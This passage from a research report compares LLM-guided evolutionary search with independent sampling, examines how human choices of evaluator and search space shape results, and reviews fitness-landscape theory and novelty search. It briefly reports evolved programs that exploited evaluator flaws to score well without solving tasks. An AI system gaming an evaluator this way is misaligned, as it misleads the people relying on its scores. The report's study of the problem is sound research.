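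| Problem (aim) | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
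| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and its users gave it more expert knowledge.

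The four problems on which independent sampling did about as well as evolutionary search fall into two groups. In the first group, the uncertainty inequality and the ratio of distances, all three methods matched or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's record. These results count against P2, because they show that a good prompt and enough samples can produce a record. The uncertainty inequality has only three numbers to adjust, so a single program containing a standard optimiser can probably find the best values by itself.

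On the other two problems, independent sampling did better than the other methods, but every method fell far short of the earlier records. Independent sampling reached a kissing number of 438, compared with 402, but both are well below the 592 that people had reached before AlphaEvolve. On sums and differences of sets, none of the three methods matched the earlier record of about 1.145. Because every method fell short, these results are weak evidence about how anyone reaches a hard goal.

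The sequential method's results are harder to dismiss. The method matched AlphaEvolve on the Heilbronn problem, where independent sampling did much worse, and slightly beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing, without using scores to choose which programs to build on. Showing the model earlier working programs may therefore help even when they haven't been selected for quality. But Jiang and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples made results much worse, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how bad the random examples are.

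The same pattern appears outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems, independent sampling and the sequential method each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, though each method had only 50 programs, which leaves evolutionary search little time to accumulate improvements. On ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours each, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, on only two, while the sequential method did so on six. The model's first drafts almost never ran in those competitions, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let it repair its programs using error messages before either simple method could compete.

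A weakness of their comparison is that their budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how misleading single runs can be. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers, EvoX ranked last when they compared typical single runs but first when they compared the best of 40.

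Keeping the best of 40 runs is also independent sampling, except that each sample is a whole run rather than a single program. FunSearch found its 512-point cap set this way, as a rare success among many runs. Users therefore have to divide their budget between starting new runs and continuing existing ones. No single split suited every system, task and budget. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about placing language models on shared servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds each.

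### Equal proposals and equal tokens

Most comparisons give each method the same number of proposals. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favours evolutionary search. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and the amount of computing depends on how many it processes. The team counted the tokens in 600 logged runs (three systems, five tasks, 40 runs of each system on each task) and in 8,000 independent samples per task.

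Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7. Evolutionary proposals use more tokens because their prompts include the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Some systems also make extra calls to steer the search, which aren't counted as proposals. At about 28,000 tokens each, 1,000 proposals use 28 million tokens, enough for roughly 5,600 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. A comparison at equal numbers of proposals would give independent sampling only 1,000 samples.

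The table shows how far the best evolved score exceeded the best sampled score. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Advantage at equal proposals | Advantage at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
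| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairings of task and system. The three exceptions were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search's advantage over independent sampling often comes from how the budget is counted. Their own figures suggest that this matters less than they conclude. With equal numbers of proposals, the advantage was already 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairings, and switching to equal tokens moved only one pairing across that threshold. (These figures exclude programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator, one of which had produced an apparent fivefold advantage.) The switch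 allowed six times as many independent samples, but this made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing, less than 0.5% on PRISM and transaction scheduling, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

This is also why they call their margins lower bounds. The comparison had to end when the 8,000 samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged runs, and its scores were still rising. With a larger budget for both methods, the gap would probably have widened.

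A margin of 5% can also matter a lot on problems where records improve by small amounts. FunSearch's 512-point cap set was 3% larger than the previous record, and AlphaEvolve improved the result for packing 26 circles by less than 0.1%, from 2.634 to 2.63586. A 4% advantage can make the difference between a new record and an unremarkable solution on such problems, but it may not be worth the effort for a programmer who only wants a decent scheduler.

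The advantage depends on the model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was again large on the Heilbronn problem (17% to 26%) and small on circle packing (1% to 7%). On the three computing tasks, it averaged 30% at equal tokens with gemini-2.5-flash, compared with about 2% with gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, it was 53% to 59% with gemini-2.5-flash. The simple model would produce this pattern if one draw from gpt-5-mini was often nearly as good as the task allows and one draw from gemini-2.5-flash was not, but Oved and colleagues do not identify the cause.

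### One survivor or a whole archive

Some research that people cite against evolutionary search is about whether elaborate archives are worth having, which is a different question. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduces the archive to one program. In each round, the model writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far. If the best edit scores at least as well, it replaces that program.

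This method beat independent sampling on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum overlap problem when both had the same number of model calls, although its average lead on the overlap problem was small. On sums and differences of sets, the two did equally well, and both fell short of AlphaEvolve. With a 20-billion-parameter open model and about 7,000 calls, the method packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863.

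Beck and colleagues then tried complicating the search on the Erdős problem by keeping several top programs, adding deliberately different ones, evolving separate groups, and showing the model what its programs had printed. None of these changes gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. They also tried storing progress in the language model by adjusting its weights slightly towards versions that had scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is the only one that counts in this kind of search.

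Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on a much larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 harnesses, meaning the code around the model that decides which earlier programs go into each prompt, across four models and three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model calls. The baseline was a loop that always edits the best program so far. No harness was significantly better than the baseline overall. The strongest followed the baseline but picked a random earlier program 20% of the time. Its result looked good by itself, but the best of 30 harnesses could easily do that well by luck. Versions with all of OpenEvolve's components ranked last.

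Both teams' simple loops are evolutionary searches by this report's definition, because each new program builds on an earlier one that selection kept. When such a loop matches AlphaEvolve, that is evidence against the value of islands and archives, but it supports P2. Only Beck and colleagues' comparison with independent sampling tests P2 directly, and selection did better on two of the three problems.

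A well-designed archive may still be valuable, especially with weaker models. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90% of its requests to small, cheap models and uses a stronger one only for occasional new approaches. It beat the best published results of five other evolutionary systems on six of seven computing tasks. LEVI spent $4.50 on most tasks, while the other systems had used frontier models and budgets of $15 to $30 per task.

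Those were other teams' published scores, so Tanveer also ran a controlled comparison that gave every system the same small model and 750 evaluations. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA, another evolutionary system, 54.4. On a second scheduling task, LEVI came close to its final score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach the same level.

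LEVI's most important step comes before evolution starts. The model writes several programs, each with instructions to differ from the earlier ones, and the archive keeps even the weak ones. Without this step, the score on the second scheduling task stayed at 42.3, about where the unimproved program had started, instead of reaching 50.2. So selection achieved almost nothing on that task without varied programs to select from. However, Tanveer didn't test independent sampling or a loop with a single survivor, and OpenEvolve is easy to beat if Gupta and colleagues are right.

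### Inside the runs

A record at the end of an evolutionary run doesn't show that evolution produced it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records from a system that cost $27.72 to run. The starting program beat all ten old records before the language model changed anything. Fourteen rounds of evolution then raised the total score by 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98, with nearly all of the gain in the first five rounds.

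Pelleriti and colleagues looked for such patterns systematically in their dataset, EvoTrace, which records 121 100-round runs of four evolutionary systems on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. They traced each run's best program back through its ancestors to the starting program. The median chain had six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, so most of the 100 rounds produced no ancestor of the best program.

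The simple model implies that accumulation can matter even when chains are short. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance, one draw has a one-in-a-million chance of making them all. Wasted rounds are also normal in a search that works by discarding failures. But if the language model usually gets each step right, four steps are few enough for independent sampling to compete, which may be why it did so well on Gideoni and colleagues' contest problems.

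Some of the waste looks avoidable. About 30% of all added code consisted of restored lines, typically deleted only five rounds before, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The increase suggests that the systems increasingly returned to code they had already tried, though undoing a bad change can be sensible.

The most common edits adjusted a numerical constant. Edits to a program's overall structure were rarer, although they had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary tuning could replace the later part of a run. They took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and used a standard optimiser to try 24 settings of their constants, leaving their structure unchanged. Tuning matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases compared. In one of these, evolution had ended at 0.521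 and tuning reached 0.886.

These results suggest that language-model evolution is a wasteful way to set constants. They don't show that selection was unnecessary, because the tuned programs came from the first half of an evolutionary run. The optimiser also used accumulation, though without a language model, because it chose later trials based on the scores of earlier ones.

Another of their experiments supports selection more directly. For each of 36 new best programs found during the runs, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replies almost always ran, but they were almost never the same program, and the median reply scored 76% as high as the original. The original was usually a lucky draw from a good prompt. Selection can keep a lucky draw and build on it when another comes, whereas independent sampling needs all the luck to occur in one program.

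### When selection adds something

Selection backfires when it keeps programs that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer questions from a mathematics contest. The answers vary between attempts, so a program's score varies too. The searches picked programs whose accuracy dropped by more than 10% on new questions, where all of them did worse than a majority vote among several answers. When the researchers measured the chosen programs more carefully, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's and the one from independent sampling. The scores were too noisy for selection to accumulate reliable improvements.

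Early scores also have to predict later ones. Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation between current and final rank was between 0 and 0.47 a tenth of the way through a run. By halfway, it exceeded 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem.

An unusually well-controlled experiment tested selection on whole runs by comparing two ways to use a budget equal to five full runs. The first method finished five runs with randomly chosen harnesses and kept the best result. The second started 12 runs and cut them to five, two and one at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, keeping those with the highest scores each time. Both methods drew on the same pool of runs. The first averaged 84.5% and the second 85.8%, with the second ahead on 11 of the 12 combinations. The gain is small but consistent, and it comes from using scores before the runs end.

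Selection therefore helps when one sample is unlikely to contain the whole solution, but the model can often improve a program it is shown and the evaluator can reliably detect the improvement. AlphaEvolve's search for a 48-multiplication method fits this description well, because many edits contributed to the solver and the evaluator rewarded partial progress, so P2 is well supported there. P2 is probably also true of FunSearch's cap set result, given the modest model and sparse prompts. Selection was unnecessary for the uncertainty inequality, where $20 of independent sampling reached the same bound.

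Whether P2 holds for a problem depends on the model. On Cloudcast, selection raised the best score by more than 50% with gemini-2.5-flash but barely raised it with gpt-5-mini.

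## What people decide in advance: the problem, the starting program and the search space

The comparisons with independent sampling gave every method the same problem and evaluator, so they could not measure how much either contributed. This leaves open another objection to C1, that perhaps the foresight came from the people who set up the search.

According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), users of AlphaEvolve and its open-source version, OpenEvolve, must prepare by hand an evaluator without loopholes, a starting program, and a description of the problem that suggests ways to improve on the known result. People also choose the problem, the skeleton, and the representation (the form in which a candidate expresses a solution).

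### How much of the route each choice contains

An exact evaluator contains almost no information about how to reach the goal. FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets checks for lines and counts points, so someone who was sure that 496 points was the maximum would have written the same code.

The choice of problem affects whether the search is likely to find a route to a solution, though it doesn't reveal the route either. Georgiev and colleagues took their 67 problems from the literature and could restate most of them as bounds on some number. Often only one side of the question suited AlphaEvolve, because a single good construction proves that a record can be beaten, while proving that nothing better exists takes an argument about every possible construction.

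A score can also contain a form of foresight. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but Georgiev and colleagues used one based on the distances between them, and the search became faster and more successful. That score rewards near misses, so it contains a person's prediction about which failed attempts are on the way to a solution.

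These predictions can be wrong. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a mathematician wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat sheets in many dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy answers, then got no feedback on whether it was getting closer to a better one. A member of Google's team proposed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, with a high penalty for each one missed, just after the mathematician had warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

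Skeletons and representations contain general guesses about what a solution looks like. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton significantly improved results, even though it ruled out some programs, because the model no longer had to rewrite familiar code and risk breaking it. For kissing numbers, experienced AlphaEvolve users learned to use search mode instead of asking for an arrangement of spheres directly, a choice that relies more on knowledge of AlphaEvolve than of spheres.

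Of the things people supply in advance, hints come closest to specifying how to reach the solution. AlphaEvolve beat the difference-basis record only after researchers gave it code for a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. It tended to make the most of the expert's advice while keeping the main idea, so in those cases a person chose the direction.

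People did not foresee all of this, and much of their contribution was itself trial and error. The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. A typical participant ran short experiments on one problem, changed the set-up after each, and only then started runs that lasted days.

### Changing the problem and keeping the search

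Gideoni and colleagues isolated the effect of the formulation with a problem called the uncertainty inequality. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a shortest distance from the origin beyond which it is never negative. Under certain conditions the two distances can't both be tiny, and the problem is to find how small their product can be.

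Nobody can search all functions, so people choose a family to search. The usual formulation adds four standard curves, built from Hermite polynomials, in adjustable proportions. With this family, human mathematicians had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried reached 0.3521.

They then rescaled the polynomials, because the original versions caused numerical errors at higher orders, and allowed eight curves instead of four. For the same $20, independent sampling, the sequential method and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 improvement that AlphaEvolve had found by searching. A search limited to the original four curves probably could not have reached 0.3482.

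Conversely, restricting the search space limited what all three methods could achieve. When Gideoni and colleagues banned circles with a radius above 0.1 from the 26-circle packing problem, every method stopped at a total radius of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the ban. The best packings need some circles with a radius of about 0.13. On the second autocorrelation problem, with functions limited to ten steps, every method stopped at about 0.868, far below the 0.961 that AlphaEvolve later reached with 50,000 steps.

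Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. The uncertainty inequality is a favourable case for that conclusion, because the search was easy and only the formulation was left to improve. But on the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling did clearly worse than the sequential method in the same search space.

Their test of hints gives weaker evidence. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known total, suggests that the circles should vary in size, and names a suitable optimiser. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, four successes would be split this way one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

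The same hints seemed to hurt the other two methods. Independent sampling dropped from 2.632 to 2.626, and the sequential method dropped from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's makers wrote the hints after seeing their system's mistakes. If so, the prompt contained lessons from earlier searches as well as knowledge about circles.

### The symmetry in FunSearch's output

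A smaller search space is sometimes better. FunSearch's best bound on the cap set capacity came after people had restricted the search to symmetric sets. The program that built the set I(12,7) treated the 12 digit positions as four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged.

Requiring this symmetry greatly shrinks the task. There are 101,376 strings of 12 digits with exactly seven non-zero digits. Rotation within the groups sorts them into 2,432 families, and a symmetric set must include all or none of each family. The reduction is greater for longer strings, which is why the restricted search could handle strings of 15 and 24 digits.

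The researchers restricted the search before running it, using information about where it would lead, so the objection is largely right about the final bound. But that information came from an earlier search. The symmetry was not in the skeleton or the starting program. The program that revealed it had evolved from a constant function and had already beaten the record. The objection is much weaker against that first record and the 512-point cap set.

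### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to support the objection in general. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A "problem" is any function *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search method tests one candidate at a time, never the same one twice, and may base each choice on all the scores so far. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*, and any sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ,

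Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *a*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible *f*. If all problems count equally, then, no method finds good scores faster than any other. Hill climbing does no better than picking at random, or than deliberately walking downhill.

For example, if there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tests first scores 1 in four of them. In the other four, each untested candidate scores 1 in two problems, so it doesn't matter which is tested next. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tests in six of the eight problems. Across all possible problems, the scores already seen give no information about the rest.

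Nearly all the functions that the no-free-lunch theorem sums over are patternless lists of scores that nobody would want to search. On real problems, similar programs often get similar scores, and good solutions often have short descriptions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hill climbing and random choice are equally good at finding cap sets, or even that no method is best for the problems people care about. It also ignores repeated tests, which matter for a language model that keeps rewriting the same program.

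A method that beats random choice must fit the problem in some way. FunSearch, for example, favours short programs, and short programs can construct some large cap sets. A person's foresight of the solution could explain the fit, but so could the model's training or a regularity in the problem that a simple method happens to exploit.

### Does setting a goal count as foreseeing the route?

A government that offers a prize for a better battery has chosen a goal and a test, but it hasn't invented the battery. Defenders of C1 can argue that people who write evaluators likewise choose a goal and a test without inventing the solution. This seems right for exact evaluators, but the argument doesn't cover hints, or scores that reward near misses.

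The hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets falls in between, because it gave a possible size but no method. A searcher who knows that a goal is reachable still has to find the steps, but can have a reason not to settle for less. The hint may also have led the model to constructions from the literature it was trained on.

Biological evolution is the strongest reply to the objection, because it produced eyes and wings though nobody chose its problem, wrote its evaluator or supplied a skeleton. So variation and selection don't need a designer to produce things that are very hard to make. However, evolution had no goal set in advance, and anything that survived and reproduced counted as a success. The eye looks like a target only in hindsight. C1 is about reaching a hard goal, and a search for a particular object can fail by not finding it, which can't happen to evolution.

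FunSearch's 512-point cap set is therefore better evidence for C1 than evolution in this one respect. The researchers fixed the goal beforehand and supplied an exact count, a constant starting function and a simple greedy skeleton. They also guessed that a short ranking function might describe a good set, which took foresight of a very general kind but much less than knowing the set itself.

### Systems that write part of their own set-up

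A machine can draft the set-up, which may be where the foresight comes from. Google's interface for AlphaEvolve includes an assistant that turns a short description into a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. The assistant's drafts were not always correct at first, and its prompt contains patterns that Google's experts had learned from using AlphaEvolve.

*LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a system that searches for equations to explain how something changes over time. A language model designs the search space by choosing which mathematical operations the equations may use. In one comparison, a fixed list of operations, chosen with knowledge of the true equations, did not account for the system's results. An automatic selector that adapted to scores without a language model did worse than the fixed list. This suggests that the model contributed knowledge about the particular problem,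 so the search still relied on foresight, but from the model instead of a person.

Other systems change how they search. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks its own progress and, when scores stall, has a language model write new rules for choosing parent programs and the kind of edit to request. On a signal-filtering task, it began by picking parents at random, then tried refining only the best program, which failed. It next combined programs that were good at different things, which produced the largest improvement in score. Its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that kept picking parents at random.

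Across 172 programming problems, EvoX's median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best competing method. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, it also had the best result or tied for the best on all eight mathematical tasks. However, the mathematical comparisons used only three runs per method, and the 40-run experiments by Oved and colleagues showed that EvoX's rank can easily change.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a coding agent run the whole search. The agent looks up past attempts in a database, runs its own experiments and decides what to submit. The paper cites the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason not to fix a strategy in advance. Gupta and colleagues found no reliably better harness among 30, which is more relevant evidence because it comes from problems people actually use.

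On 11 mathematical and computing tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat four other systems that used the same model. One of the four, CORAL, is an earlier system that also lets agents direct the search, and it matched or beat the other three, including EvoX. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, however, CORAL did worse than EvoX. After $100 of model use, AgentDiscover's program took 960 cycles, EvoX's took 1,098 and CORAL's took 1,148. Each figure comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies their agents used.

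A system can also rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on predicting which papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The median scores were 0.710 and 0.372. An earlier self-improving system, which the researchers had customised by hand for each task, scored 0.590 and 0.348, but neither difference was statistically significant. When they froze the improvement procedure, the scores fell to 0 and 0.213. On these tasks, the system did about as well without a person's customisation as the earlier system did with it.

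People still direct some successful searches. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026) reports new results on building large networks in which every point has few links but is only a few steps from every other point. A person directed that search while working with a language model in a web browser, and no one has tested whether a second model could direct it instead.

In EvoX, AgentDiscover and the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people still chose the tasks and set the evaluators. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to repair several evaluators from earlier work because programs could score well without solving the task. Gideoni and colleagues changed the evaluator for the uncertainty inequality so that it accepted a wider family of functions, but none of the three systems was allowed to make that kind of change. An agent that plans its own experiments can use foresight during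 the search, so AgentDiscover's successes are poor evidence for P3, however little its users planned.

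## Which goals can be reached by small scored steps

P4, the premise that the conditions behind these successes hold for other goals, depends heavily on how scores change from step to step. A search without foresight learns about a candidate only by scoring it, so it can progress only if candidates partway to the goal score better than those further back. In a fitness landscape, where scores are heights, two candidates are neighbours if a single variation can turn one into the other. A hill climber needs a slope that leads to the goal, because it wanders on flat ground and cannot cross a valley.

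### A phrase from *Hamlet*

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagines a monkey typing 28 characters at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. There are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰, and only one of them is "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Dawkins then wrote a program that starts with a random string. In each generation, it copies the string repeatedly with occasional errors and keeps the copy that most resembles the phrase. It reached the phrase in 43 generations. Even with a thousand copies in each generation, that would be only 43,000 attempts.

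A search can reach a goal by small scored steps when the score gives partial credit. A string with ten correct letters scores higher than one with nine, so the program can find the letters separately and keep the ones it has.

Dawkins pointed out that the program is flawed as a model of evolution because it compares every string with a target known in advance, and evolution has no such target. The flaw also limits what we can learn from the example about searching for programs. Dawkins had to know the phrase to write the evaluator, so the search could not find anything new to him, whereas FunSearch's evaluator for cap sets could be written without knowing the solution. The phrase program shows how quickly selection works when every correct letter raises the score, but hard problems may not have a score that rewards each small step toward a solution.

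### Five ways to score the same goal

Mathematicians have worked out how long selection takes on landscapes of different shapes. They usually study the *(1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps one string of bits. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with a small probability, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Suppose the string has 100 bits, each bit flips with probability 1/100, and exactly one string is the goal. The average number of trials needed to reach the goal then depends on how strings are scored.

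| How the score works | Trials needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Every correct bit earns a point | about 1,070 |
| Correct bits count only up to the first wrong one | about 8,600 |
| Every correct bit earns a point, but the last five must change together | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Only the complete answer scores | about 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Wrong bits earn points, but the complete answer scores highest | on the order of 10²⁰⁰ |

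The first row is Dawkins's phrase-matching task with two symbols instead of 27. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) gives the average number of trials as roughly *e* *n* ln *n* − 1.89*n* for *n* bits. A random string starts with about half its bits right, and early improvements come quickly because many flips would help. The end is slower because, when one wrong bit remains, a trial has to flip that bit and no other, which happens about once in 270 trials. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017), no function with a single best string is easier for this algorithm, so a thousand trials is the best case.

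In the second row, the algorithm must get the bits right in a fixed order. That takes only about eight times as long, because each correct bit still raises the score once the bits before it are right.

In the third row, the score rises until 95 bits are correct, but strings with 96 to 99 correct bits score worse than all others. The algorithm gets stuck at 95 until one trial flips all five wrong bits and leaves the rest unchanged. The chance of that is (1/100)⁵ × (99/100)⁹⁵, or about one in 26 billion. If only two bits had to flip together, it would take about 27,000 trials on average. Three would take about 2.7 million, more than the roughly one million programs behind FunSearch's results.

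In the fourth row, every wrong string scores the same, so the algorithm wanders at random. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, reports an average of about 1.58 × 2ⁿ trials. Guessing strings independently would take only 2ⁿ, because the algorithm wastes 37% of its trials on copies with no bit changed. At a billion trials a second, the algorithm would need about 60 trillion years.

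The last row is a trap, where the algorithm climbs steadily to the string in which every bit is wrong and can leave it only by flipping all 100 bits at once. Selection does far worse here than ignoring the scores and listing every string in order, which would finish within about 10³⁰ trials.

All five rows have the same goal and algorithm, but they differ in how well the score tracks the real distance to the goal. In 1995, Jones and Forrest proposed this match between score and distance as a measure of a problem's difficulty. The choice of goal string makes no difference. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), which describes AI agents that prove results of this kind, hides the correct string so that no method can succeed by having the answer built in.

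### Scores that lead away from the goal

A problem is *deceptive* if better scores lead away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later worked together on *Evolution through Large Models*, proposed a radical remedy called *novelty search*. It ignores the goal when it chooses which candidates to vary, and rewards those that behave unlike earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate *x* is

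ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

the average distance from its behaviour to the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past novelties. The search still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

They tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small evolved neural network controlled each robot, which could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. One search scored robots by how close they finished to the goal. Novelty search scored them by how different their finishing positions were from those of other robots. A third search picked parents at random. Each search had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations.

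Novelty search and goal-based search both always solved a moderately deceptive maze, but novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and goal-based search took 56,334. A harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and the true route first led away from it. Goal-based search solved that maze in three of 40 runs, random selection in four, and novelty search in 39. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that on even more deceptive mazes, novelty search succeeded in 85 and 48 runs out of 100 and goal-based search in none.

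In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley conclude that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful its score is for choosing a direction. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend this to science, education and other parts of life, and argue that people often achieve great things by not aiming at them. They give the example of early electronic computers, which depended on vacuum tubes that engineers had developed for radio and telephones. Someone who set out centuries earlier to build a computer would have had no reason to work on radio.

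One objection is that the maze experiment used a poor score, since closeness to the goal ignored the walls. If the researchers had scored robots by the walking distance still to go, the dead ends would no longer have scored well, so the experiment may show only that a bad measure of progress is worse than none. Lehman and Stanley can answer that writing the better score requires a map, which nobody has for ambitious goals. That answer is fair where the route is unknown, but people often know something about the route. A few mazes also can't show how often a goal's natural score misleads.

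Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is measured. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that people choose this measure, so their beliefs determine what the search explores. In the maze, measuring the finishing position helped a lot, because the goal was a position. When Lehman and Stanley instead described each robot only by its closeness to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-based search in 2. Robots could now do something new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

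*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that novelty search can do badly if the range of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. Size alone does not seem to be the problem. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot by 200 positions along its path, and the search worked about as well as before, though all of those positions were relevant to the task.

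The theoretical paper *Novelty search* argues that in the long run the method amounts to uniform random search over behaviours. That can still be much better than random search over neural networks, because countless networks produce the same behaviour, such as finishing in the same corner. However, it works only if there are few enough different behaviours to sample. If every 100-bit string counts as a separate behaviour, searching for new ones means slowly listing all of the roughly 10³⁰ strings.

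AlphaEvolve's archive keeps different kinds of programs but prefers the better scorer within each kind. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) compares MAP-Elites, the algorithm that inspired part of that archive, with a simpler evolutionary algorithm on two classes of problem, and proves that MAP-Elites has an advantage on both. One class is set cover, where the task is to cover every item in a list using the cheapest selection of available groups. MAP-Elites has the advantage because good candidates of one kind can serve as stepping stones to another kind that is hard to reach directly.

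None of these methods predicts where a step will lead, so they extend C1 to some goals with misleading scores, as long as someone has chosen a useful way to tell candidates apart.

### What selection can learn in reasonable time

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked a more general question in "Evolvability" (2006): which kinds of behaviour can mutation and selection produce without taking an absurd amount of time? In Valiant's model, an organism's behaviour is a function that responds to each situation with +1 or −1. For every situation *x* there is an ideal response *f*(*x*). An organism with the function *r* performs at the level

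Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*),

where *D*(*x*) is the probability of meeting situation *x*. Perfect agreement gives 1, and an organism that is right half the time gets 0.

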